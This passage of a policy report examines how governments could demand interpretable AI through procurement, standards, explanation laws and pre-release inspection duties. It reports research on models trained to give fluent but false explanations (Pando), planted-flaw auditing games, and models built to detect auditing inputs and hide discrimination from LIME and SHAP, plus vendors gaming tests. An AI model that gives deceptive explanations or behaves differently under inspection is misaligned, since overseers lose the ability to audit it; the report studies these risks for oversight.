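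To justify a 10% price adjustment, the agency would need to know how much harm it could prevent by understanding the system better. Suppose a serious failure would cost $20 million. If inspection cut the probability of failure from 10% to 5%, choosing the opaque system would add an average of $1 million in expected losses, or 10% of its $10 million bid. If inspection cut the probability only to 7%, the added loss would be $0.6 million and the opaque system should win. No one has measured these probabilities, and today's best-documented auditing tool misses most planted flaws.

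Governments already use surcharges that nobody has derived from evidence. Under the Buy American rules, US civilian agencies generally add 20% to a foreign bid when the lowest domestic bid comes from a large company, and 30% when it comes from a small one. The Defense Department adds 50%. But officials can check where a company made its product, whereas the Federation's memo describes defining a ranking of interpretability as "currently challenging".

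A percentage also yields too little when vendors charge almost nothing. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year of their chatbots for $1, so a 10% share would be ten cents. A fixed sum based on how the agency will use the system would avoid this problem.

Agencies could also treat interpretability as a technical merit instead of using a surcharge. US purchasing rules already let officials choose a more expensive bid if its technical merits are worth the difference. This approach involves less false precision than a surcharge, but it gives losing bidders more to dispute.

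### Testing whether an explanation predicts behaviour

If an explanation of a system is true, people who have read it should predict the system's behaviour better than people who haven't. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built the *Pando* benchmark on this idea. They trained 720 copies of a small Google model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. In one scenario, the model decided whether to break a safety policy, and the rule might depend on the level of oversight and whether logging was on. Each case listed ten facts, and the rule used one to four of them.

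An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, then predicted the model's other decisions. Some of the models had learned to explain their decision rule truthfully, some had learned no explanation, and others had learned to confidently cite irrelevant facts.

When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as using any tool. When they didn't, gradient-based tools improved the predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. An automated search through 78 further experiments found only modest improvements.

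The rules were far simpler than anything a frontier model does, so the benchmark is better for identifying weak tools than for proving that a tool is ready for use. It also shows that a vendor can train a model to produce fluent but entirely false explanations, so a contract that merely requires explanations would be of little use to the buyer.

### Testing whether the named mechanism matters

A stricter test changes the part of the model that an explanation identifies and checks whether the output changes as predicted. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), is built on such experiments and has two tracks.

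One track tests methods for finding a circuit, the set of components that performs a task. The researchers replace the activations outside the proposed circuit with activations from a different input. They then calculate how much of the model's behaviour survives:

*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(empty))

Here *m* measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the one that would be right for the other input, and the "empty" circuit is the model with every component replaced. If the whole model scores 5, the empty circuit 1 and the proposed circuit 4, then *f* is 0.75. The benchmark combines results for circuits of many sizes, so a method can't score well just by including most of the model in its circuit.

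The other track tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular idea, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. The researchers run the model on 30 + 47, which has no carry, and copy the activations from the place the method identified into the run on 17 + 25. If the method has found the right place, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

The circuit track separated good methods from guesses. On a task that asks GPT-2 to complete a sentence with the right name, a leading method scored 0.03 and random circuits scored 0.75, where 0 is a perfect match to the model's behaviour. The results for finding stored ideas were less encouraging. No method reliably found the carried 1 in addition problems, and sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. In one test on science questions, a method given the target concept in advance succeeded 74% of the time on average across the model's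 layers, compared with 69% for neurons and 55% for sparse autoencoders.

The benchmark covers four open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and tasks such as two-digit sums and school science. In the track on stored ideas, the researchers exclude every question the model gets wrong. This makes the experiments cleaner, but buyers mostly want explanations of errors.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) reported on an open contest that used the benchmark in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Four teams entered ten methods, and several beat the earlier results. But when Llama 3.1 8B answered simple multiple-choice questions, one of the strongest circuit methods scored 0.45, while an older and simpler method scored 0.09 (lower is better). A vendor allowed to choose the task could easily pick one that favored its own method.

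A bigger problem for purchasing is that these benchmarks rank interpretability methods, not the AI systems that agencies buy. A good score shows that a method works on certain models, but not that Claude is easier to understand than GPT-6 Astra. To compare products, an agency would have to apply the same methods to each vendor's model, which requires access to the models' internals.

### Testing whether a method finds a planted flaw

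An auditing game has a clear right answer, but the result may depend on how the examiner planted the flaw. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), the way researchers train a quirk into a model strongly affects how easily interpretability methods can read it. An examiner could therefore make a test too easy without realising it. A fair standard would need flaws planted by different teams using different methods.

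Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, criticise existing benchmarks as too artificial. They use strong models from a mathematics contest that attracted more than 4,000 teams, rather than models with planted flaws. An entrant receives a problem that a model solved correctly and must judge whether the model would still succeed if, for example, the sides of a triangle had different lengths. The benchmark has 180 problems, half of them previously unpublished. The organisers keep 30 problems for the final test and run each entry on their own machines with no internet connection.

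In early trials on an 8-billion-weight model, a probe of the activations was right 58% of the time and a method based on the model's confidence 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The margins of error were about 8 and 10 points, so the trials don't clearly show which method is better. A method could also do well here without explaining anything, since low confidence may signal shaky reasoning whatever its cause.

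Comparing explanations with those of human experts is an alternative, but the results can mislead. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tried it with an AI agent that explained components of circuits from six published analyses. The agent seemed to do well, but its underlying model had memorised at least one of the analyses and could guess others from superficial clues. Some of the experts' explanations were also doubtful. One component supposedly attended to the previous word, but in a check of 150 texts, that word received its strongest attention only 42% of the time.

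### What US agencies ask vendors for now

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the US government, introduced a contract clause for large language models on October 19, 2026. The clause applies when a language model is a "material feature" of the purchase and handles government data directly (Mondaq, *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*, 2026).

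Under the clause, a system that reasons, looks up documents or acts in several steps must provide a summary of the steps it records. Officials can read the summary on screen or retrieve it as an audit trail. GSA specified that vendors don't have to explain the model's internal reasoning, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The records will help officials find out what an AI agent did, but not why.

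FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government may also run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend a system at any time. GSA could choose interpretability as one of those factors. But the clause, as FedScoop describes it, doesn't explicitly give the government a right to a model's activations, so a vendor could argue that the tests cover only outputs.

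Vendors have already persuaded GSA to relax much of the clause. GSA's March 2026 draft banned AI components from foreign companies, but the agency dropped the ban by June. After receiving more than 75 comments on the June draft, GSA narrowed the clause's scope and largely replaced a requirement for "unbiased AI principles" with one for "reasonable efforts" to be accurate and objective. Will (2026) points out in *‘Hallelujah’* that the executive order behind those principles still governs purchases. An interpretability requirement would face similar pressure, particularly if vendors could show that nobody knew how to measure compliance.

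The clause gives one small advantage to systems that are easier to study, because main contractors don't have to impose the foreign-control rules on suppliers of fully open models. The exemption doesn't cover models that are only open-weight. GSA plans a formal rule with another round of public comment, which would be a good time to propose interpretability terms.

The White House budget office set broader rules in April 2025. Agencies must test "high-impact" AI before they use it, monitor it afterwards and provide human oversight. The rules don't include an interpretability measure that agencies could use to compare bids.

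### The proposed NIST working group

Bau and colleagues wanted an AI Interpretability and Control Standards Working Group at NIST that would write technical standards, record best practice and set research priorities.

The standard they described most fully would have companies open their models to outside experiments through a service like NDIF. They compared this to the web, where a server's code stays secret but anyone can read and analyse the pages it sends. An important advantage for purchasing is that an agency can check whether a vendor provides the service even if nobody can score how well people understand the model.

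NIST does not appear to have created the group. It already has an AI Standards Coordination Working Group, which promotes consistent policies on AI standards across federal agencies and has no special focus on interpretability. NIST also published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. One principle is that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached its output, but the document provides no test that a buyer could put in a contract.

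Since the proposal, NIST and CAISI have mostly worked on measuring what AI systems can do and how secure they are:

- In February 2026 NIST published statistical guidance that separates a model's score on a fixed set of questions from its likely score on similar ones, according to Jamison (2026), in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*.
- In March CAISI agreed to help GSA develop ways to evaluate AI for federal buyers. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) lists performance, security and functionality as the subjects.
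- By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, as Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported.
- In July NIST opened a platform that grades models on data it keeps to itself, which Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, described.
- In November it requested comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring how much AI help improves people's performance. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's new term for AI.

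NIST may work on common methods for tracing and observing AI systems' behaviour, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Of NIST's plans, this is the closest to interpretability.

NIST hasn't made interpretability a priority, but it could adapt much of this work to the field. Secret test data would make it harder for vendors to prepare for an interpretability test. The statistical guidance would help officials avoid choosing a bid because of a small difference in scores that may be due to chance. NIST could also run an uplift study, giving an interpretability tool to some auditors but not others and comparing what they find.

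### European and international standards

International bodies have produced more guidance on explaining AI systems than tests of those explanations. In 2025 the two main global standards organisations, ISO and IEC, published TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability and interpretability. It describes aims and approaches for different stages of a system's life, but does not include a score that buyers could use to compare frontier models.

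The engineering association IEEE came closer to a ranking with its 2021 standard 7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems. It defines levels from 0 to 5 for groups such as users and accident investigators. A system can reach one of the higher levels for users by offering an explanation of its latest action on request. Purchasers could put these levels in a contract today, but vendors can meet them largely by providing features like this one, which the models in Pando that gave false reasons also had.

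In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act, including on transparency and human oversight. The two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025. The standards concern high-risk uses such as recruitment, so even when complete they won't rank general-purpose models by how well people understand their internals. Governments also compare testing methods through an international network. NIST reports that CAISI hosted the network's members in December 2025, but the meeting was about automated evaluation.

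### When government buying has worked

Integrated circuits are the classic example of government purchasing creating a market. John Tilton collected the figures in *International Diffusion of Technology: The Case of Semiconductors* (1971). In 1962 the US military and space programmes bought all the integrated circuits made in the country, at an average price of $50. By 1968 the average price was $2.33 and the government's share had fallen to 37%, while total sales had grown from $4 million to $312 million. Early government orders let manufacturers gain experience before ordinary customers could afford the product. Prices might have fallen without these orders, though probably more slowly.

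Green building provides stronger causal evidence. Some Californian cities required new public buildings to meet LEED, a private rating system for environmental design. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (2014), Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel compared these cities with similar ones that had no such policy. They found that the policies also led private developers to adopt LEED and local professionals to train in it. A government preference for interpretable AI could spread in the same way if banks and hospitals adopted the government's test and auditors learned to run it.

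LEED also shows the risk of a rating that measures the wrong thing. *Do LEED-Certified Buildings Save Energy? Yes, but…* (Newsham, Mancini and Birt, 2009) found that certified buildings used 18% to 39% less energy per unit of floor area on average, but that 28% to 35% of them used more than comparable ordinary buildings. Certification level had little connection with measured energy use. Energy meters revealed the problem, but interpretability has no equivalent, so a poor rating could stay in use for much longer.

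### Standards that come too early

Governments can back the wrong technology through their purchasing rules, as the US did with computer networking. From August 1990, federal agencies had to specify the OSI family of protocols when they bought new networking systems. The rival internet protocols were already working and spreading quickly, and NIST dropped the requirement in 1995. The requirement did little to change the market, but vendors and agencies spent money on a standard that few people used.

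An interpretability standard written in early 2024 could have made the same mistake with sparse autoencoders. Standards should therefore specify a result, such as better predictions of a model's errors, let vendors choose the method, and expire unless renewed. Julia Lane's report for NIST, *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (2026), considers how to judge whether AI standards work. GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards* reports her view that interpretability standards could help users trust AI systems. A drop in undetected failures would be a better measure of success than trust.

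Vendors will also design their systems to pass whatever test decides contracts, which is the danger Amodei saw in training models on inspection results. Keeping the questions secret only reduces this risk, since a company that bids repeatedly will learn what kind of question to expect. Testers could also keep some of their interpretability methods secret.

### How much influence a government has

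The US government bought every early integrated circuit, but it is a minor customer of the frontier AI companies. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI's revenue that year was roughly $13 billion, so the full $200 million, even if paid in a single year, would have been about 1.5% of it. This comparison excludes other agencies and governments, but they would have to spend far more than that to become a major source of income.

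If ignoring a government preference would lose OpenAI $200 million of sales at a 50% profit, the company would rationally spend up to $100 million to satisfy it. That could pay for a good interpretability team, better tools and a secure service for government auditors, but it would not persuade the company to redesign its main model if the new version worked less well for everyone else. Researchers are trying to build larger models that are understandable by design, as in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), but a purchasing preference is more likely to help small suppliers sell such models for specialised work than to change the leading chatbots.

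Computer security is a discouraging example of weak demand. In 1983 the Defense Department published the "Orange Book", which ranked computer systems by how secure their design was and how thoroughly their makers could prove it. Digital Equipment Corporation spent years on a system for the top rank, then cancelled it in 1990 because it expected too few sales. Steven Lipner, who worked on the project, describes the scheme's failure in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015). Evaluations were slow, and government customers often preferred newer products with more features.

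An agency could start with requirements it can already check. For a high-stakes system, it could ask vendors to give its auditors secure access to activations, the vendor's own interpretability tools and enough time to use them. In scoring bids, it could award a few points for these terms and none for a claim that the model is "interpretable". If the audits later helped predict which systems failed, the agency would have its first evidence for choosing a surcharge.

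## Laws that already require automated decisions to be explained

Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to tell rejected applicants why they were turned down. Lenders can't opt out of this law, whereas vendors can avoid the requirements in a government contract by not bidding for it. The EU's current data protection law has given people a right to information about automated decisions since 2018. These laws are the closest thing to a test of how companies and researchers respond when a government requires explanations. The test is imperfect because most of the models involved predict from a short list of facts and are far simpler than language models.

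### What each law demands

| Law | Who must explain | Who receives the explanation | What it must contain | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The lender | The rejected applicant | The main specific reasons | In force |
| US guidance on model risk | The bank | Its own staff and supervisors | Evidence that a model is sound | Revised in April 2026, not enforceable |
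| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The organisation responsible for the automated decision | The person affected | The procedure and principles actually applied | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The developer of a high-risk system | The organisation that uses the system | Enough information to interpret the output | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses the system | The person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally in force since August 2026 |

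A US lender that rejects a credit application must normally respond within 30 days, and either give its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. But the official commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" without explaining how or why that counted against the applicant. It also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

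The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied these duties to AI in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022) states that lenders can't use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. In a footnote, the CFPB warned that explanations produced after the fact only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check them. In the second circular, the CFPB (2023) told lenders not to pick reasons from its sample form unless they matched the actual reasons.

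The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it cited compliance costs and a plan to reduce enforcement, and did not specifically dispute either circular's statements about AI. The act and the regulation still require lenders to give reasons. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three later changes to the regulation, none of which concerns the notice of reasons. One of them ended liability under the regulation for neutral policies that disproportionately harm a protected group. That liability had given lenders another motive to study their models.

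Bank supervisors once came closer to requiring banks to understand their models. Their 2011 guidance asked banks to document each model well enough for an outsider to understand its operation, limits and main assumptions. Banks relied heavily on this guidance, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Its replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for not following the new guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices.

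The new guidance mentions "interpretability measures" once, as something that may be more practical than evaluating a model's theory. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for public comment on those systems. For now, the guidance gives banks no particular reason to study the internals of a language model.

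### The €10 phone contract

European law goes further than American law in requiring an organisation to describe how it used a person's data, as well as give the result. The leading case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and disclosed a score suggesting that her credit was very good.

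In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. They must be able to understand the explanation, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. An organisation also cannot refuse to explain because its system is too complicated. The Court's standard differs from the view of an expert appointed by a Vienna court, who thought that CK, the person scored in the case, needed the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each of her characteristics, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers.

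The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a general rule that put trade secrets ahead of the person's access to this information.

The right applies to decisions made solely by automated means. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes an earlier ruling that a credit score itself counts as such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A credit agency therefore can't avoid the duty to explain by leaving the final refusal to its client.

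### The AI Act's moving dates

Article 13 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). It was due to apply to uses such as recruitment and education from August 2026, but was postponed, partly because technical standards and guidance were late (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*). It will now apply to those uses from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028.

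Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system's output to make a decision that seriously affects them. Unlike the GDPR right, it can cover decisions made partly by a human. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

Article 86 took effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's July amendment postponed a different chapter of the act, which contains the rules that define a high-risk system. The amendment also largely exempts systems already in use when those rules start, unless their design changes significantly. Someone who invoked Article 86 today would probably face a dispute over whether it covered the system.

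### How software turns a score into reasons

Lenders traditionally used scorecards, which award points for facts such as income and add them up. Staff could find the reasons for a refusal by checking where the applicant lost the most points. Newer models combine facts in ways that a sum of points can't represent, so lenders need post-hoc explanations, which are produced after the fact for models that weren't designed to be understood.

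The best-known tools for explaining automated decisions are LIME and SHAP. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 85%, and its model bases that estimate only on missed payments and debt. Ana has missed two payments and has high debts.

| Missed payments | Debts | Estimated chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|
| None | Low | 90% |
| Two | Low | 80% |
| None | High | 70% |
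| Two | High | 40% (Ana) |

SHAP compares Ana with another applicant, such as one who was narrowly approved with low debts and no missed payments. It then divides the 50-point difference in their estimates between Ana's missed payments and her debts. If the missed payments are changed to match Ana's first, the estimate falls by 10 points, and changing the debts lowers it by another 40. In the opposite order, the debts lower it by 20 points and the missed payments by 30. SHAP averages the two orders, which attributes 20 points to the missed payments and 30 to the debts.

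Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), took the calculation from a 1953 method for sharing a team's winnings among its members. For a model with *n* facts, the weight of fact *i* is:

*φᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *S* is a set of the other facts that have already changed to the applicant's values, |*S*| is the number of facts in it, and *v* is the model's estimate. The sum covers every possible *S*. A model that uses 20 facts has about a million combinations, so the software usually estimates the weights from a sample or uses a shortcut that suits the type of model.

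LIME, from *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), makes many altered copies of Ana's application and records the model's estimate for each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving more influence to the copies closest to the original. If each changed fact cut a copy's influence to a quarter of what it was, LIME would assign 26 points to the missed payments and 36 to the debts. These don't add up to the 50-point difference that SHAP divides up, because LIME measures how the model behaves near Ana's application.

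Both methods can work with black-box access, since they need only the model's outputs for altered applications. They can produce a reason to put in the letter without anyone learning what happens inside the model.

### Did the laws cause the research?

LIME and SHAP became two of the most cited methods in machine learning, but the law probably wasn't the main reason. US lenders had been required to give reasons for their decisions for about 40 years before LIME appeared, and they had done so with scorecards. The LIME paper is mostly about whether users should trust a model, and the SHAP paper is mostly about the tension between accuracy and interpretability. Deep learning had also made models much harder to interpret, and DARPA started its Explainable AI programme at about the same time.

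*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) offers some evidence about who used these methods, based on interviews with about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations. It concludes that most explanations went to engineers debugging a model, who would have wanted the tools without any law, and that few reached the people affected by the model's decisions.

The link to the law is much clearer for counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have had to be different for them to get another result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2018) proposed them for the GDPR as a way to satisfy the law's aims without requiring anyone to understand the model's internals. Many computer scientists then worked on how to calculate them. The Court of Justice suggested something very similar to the judges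 in CK's case.

Researchers responded to the European law before its meaning was clear. Goodman and Flaxman predicted in 2016 that it would create a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued a year later that it contained no such right, and the Court did not settle the question until 2025. An ambiguous duty can evidently attract researchers, but it also lets companies follow the least demanding interpretation for years.

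Credit law also encouraged some work on models that are easier to read. In 2018 the credit bureau Equifax announced a neural network in which each factor could push the score in only one direction, which let it generate the reasons lenders must give. The same year FICO, which sells credit scores, ran a public contest on explaining credit models. But medical researchers did similar work without a legal duty. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) described a readable model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower-risk because hospitals had been giving them more intensive care. A hospital that trusted the model could have sent those patients home.

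On this evidence, the laws kept readable models in use and increased demand for explanations of individual decisions, but did little to advance research on the internals of language models. A scorecard has perhaps 20 inputs, whereas a language model may read thousands of words, and knowing which words mattered wouldn't show how the model got from those words to its answer.

### Explanations that disagree

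The main reason the lender gives Ana for rejecting her depends on which applicants it compares her with. Suppose most applicants have high debts but no missed payments. Ana's estimate is 30 points lower than theirs, and SHAP attributes the whole difference to her missed payments. Her debts, which were the main reason in the earlier comparison, now contribute nothing. The commentary on Regulation B lets a lender compare a rejected applicant either with people who narrowly passed or with all applicants, so both letters could be defensible.

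Different tools also often explain the same decision differently. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 said they often encountered conflicting explanations. They then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets, one of them about German borrowers. They checked whether the methods identified the same inputs as most important, ranked them in the same order and gave the same answer on whether each raised or lowered the model's output. The results often differed, and many users resolved the conflict by choosing a method they already liked.

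Explanation tools such as LIME and SHAP can disagree without any of them being faulty, because they measure slightly different things. A bank that fears a lawsuit can therefore pick the least embarrassing of several true explanations. Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that this freedom to choose makes the methods unsuitable when the organisation explaining a decision and the person receiving the explanation have opposing interests.

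### Explanations that hide discrimination

A dishonest lender could go further and build a model to deceive the tools. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed how in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). Both tools test a model on artificial applications, many of which don't resemble any real person's. The researchers trained a detector to tell artificial applications from real ones. Their model used a discriminatory rule when the detector classified an application as real and a harmless rule when it classified one as artificial.

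One experiment used data on 1,000 German loan applicants. The model based its decisions on gender alone for real applicants, but on the size of loan payments relative to income for artificial ones. Other experiments used data on criminal defendants and on crime in different communities, and hid the models' use of race. LIME correctly ranked the protected trait first before the disguise but mostly stopped doing so afterwards. SHAP was harder to fool, but the disguise often worked on it too.

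Few lenders are likely to attempt this, since it would be deliberate fraud and an investigator with the code could find the detector. The experiment matters more to a regulator that plans to accept a company's LIME or SHAP results as evidence of fairness. Explanation tools look more promising when used honestly. FinRegLab's *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), a study with Stanford researchers, tested tools from seven companies on credit models. Some of the tools reliably identified the factors behind individual refusals, even for complex models, but none was best at everything.

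### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks lenders and courts should stop relying on post-hoc explanations of black box models for important decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the model could replace it. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the person affected can't tell whether theirs is one of those cases.

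Rudin also disputes the belief that readable models are less accurate. For data made up of meaningful facts, such as a credit history, many different models usually perform about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. One of her examples predicts that a defendant will be rearrested within two years if the defendant:

- is a man aged 18 to 20;
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences; or
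- has more than three previous offences.

These rules were about as accurate on data from Florida as COMPAS, a commercial tool that can use more than 130 factors. Rudin does not recommend them as a policy, but they show that a court might gain little from a secret formula.

Rudin's team made the same point in FICO's contest. The organisers wanted entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but her team instead submitted a model that sorted facts about borrowers into ten small scores and combined those into a final one. Rudin and Radin report in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019) that the best black boxes were less than 1% more accurate than this model, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

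Credit histories may be an easy case, however, because they give a model a short list of meaningful facts to work from. A language model has no such list, and the Google DeepMind team sees no sign that readable designs will compete with the most capable models. Even in lending, a 1% improvement could be worth a lot to a large bank, although the bank would first have to show that the improvement was real.

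Another objection is that readers don't always benefit from a readable model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because the extra detail distracted them. A trained auditor might do better, and only a readable model would let the auditor check every rule.

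Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. Her milder alternative would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. This seems the better place to start, because regulators would learn how much accuracy a ban would sacrifice in each field.

### What people gained

The laws did more for applicants than for research. A rejected borrower who reads "missed payments" can check whether the payments were missed. US credit law also entitles someone rejected because of a credit report to a free copy, and errors in these reports are common. The Federal Trade Commission's 2012 study of 1,001 consumers found that about one in five disputed something on their reports and had a credit bureau correct it. About 5% of consumers moved into a better risk category. The study shows how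 a useful rejection letter can help, though it didn't measure how many people find errors because of one.

Keeping reasons on file also helps investigators. In 2019, customers accused Goldman Sachs of giving women lower credit limits than men on the Apple Card. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and found no unlawful discrimination. Goldman could identify the factors behind the decisions customers had complained about, but the regulator still criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

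European rights have been slower to produce results. An Austrian court ruled for CK in October 2019, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already told her enough. More than five years later, the Court of Justice was still deciding what an adequate explanation would contain. Workers have had some success, including in 2023, when an Amsterdam appeal court ordered the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to tell drivers more about automated decisions that affected them.

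### Asking for more than a plausible reason

A duty to give someone reasons encourages a company to find reasons that the person will accept and a regulator won't question. SHAP can supply them with little effort, so the company doesn't need to find out how its model works. If Ana's letter gave her debts as the reason, it would be accurate in a sense, but the lender would still refuse her if she paid them off, because her estimate would rise only to 80%.

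Governments could require these letters to list a set of changes that would have led to approval. Ana's letter would then list both lower debts and a clean payment record. To check the letters, a regulator could take 1,000 rejected applications, make the changes named in each letter and run the model again. If it approved only 600, the other 400 letters would be wrong. This rule would help applicants a good deal, but it wouldn't speed up interpretability research, because the regulator could check the letters with only black-box access to the model.

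A rule would create demand for interpretability only if it set a task for which the model's internals are useful. Reducing bias in hiring is one example. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks had language models screen job candidates. When the prompts included realistic details about the employer, the models' interview recommendation rates differed by up to 12% between races or between men and women. Telling the models not to discriminate did not reliably solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks then found and neutralised the directions in the models' activations that represented race and gender, which reduced the gap to below 2.5% in every test.

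They had found the bias by comparing outputs and needed interpretability only to repair it. But a law that required developers to keep such gaps small under realistic conditions would give them a reason to pay for this research, and to use whichever method worked best. The law would have to apply to developers because an employer that rents a closed model can't change its activations. The European Commission still has to write guidance on Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, which include the duties on developers of hiring systems. It could add a test for such gaps under realistic conditions before those duties take effect in December 2027.

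## Requiring companies to inspect models before release

The strongest rule in this debate would require developers to examine a frontier model's internals before releasing it. Other rules do not require this, since a company can meet a disclosure duty by stating that it never looked inside its model, and an explanation duty by testing the model from outside.

### A duty to try, to pass, or to wait for better tools

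Under a duty to try, a developer would have to inspect the model and file its findings, but no finding would block the release. The law would need to define a serious attempt, because otherwise a company could comply by running one probe for an afternoon. It could require developers to inspect the final version of the model, use two unrelated methods, run an experiment that changes the model's activations, and spend a minimum amount. If the minimum were 1% of the training cost, the developer of a model that cost $500 million to train would have to spend at least $5 million on inspection.

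Under a duty to pass, the developer could release the model only if the inspection found nothing seriously wrong. This gives companies the strongest reason both to improve the tools and to game them. The government would have to define what counts as a pass.

A triggered duty would become law now but take effect only when interpretability tools met a stated standard, such as finding 80% of planted flaws in a secret test. Companies would have time to prepare and would not have to carry out inspections that the tools can't yet support. The weakness is that these companies may also control how fast the tools improve, and therefore when the duty takes effect.

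### How the Clean Air Act forced a technology

A technology-forcing rule sets a requirement that existing technology can't meet, in the hope that industry will develop technology that can. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 is probably the country's most famous example, according to a Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2016) study of car pollution.

California had earlier tried a trigger in a 1960 law, which would require exhaust controls on new cars only after the state had approved at least two devices that worked at a reasonable cost. Carmakers said they couldn't fit controls before the 1967 model year. In 1964 the state approved four devices from independent companies, which brought the rule into force for 1966 models. Within months the carmakers announced that they could meet the 1966 date by modifying their own engines.

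A better technology, the catalytic converter, already existed in crude form. The engineer Eugene Houdry had built one by the late 1950s, according to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*. The converter sits in the exhaust pipe, where a metal such as platinum helps carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. Carmakers showed little interest. The US government accused them of conspiring for years to keep pollution controls off the market, and they settled the case in 1969.

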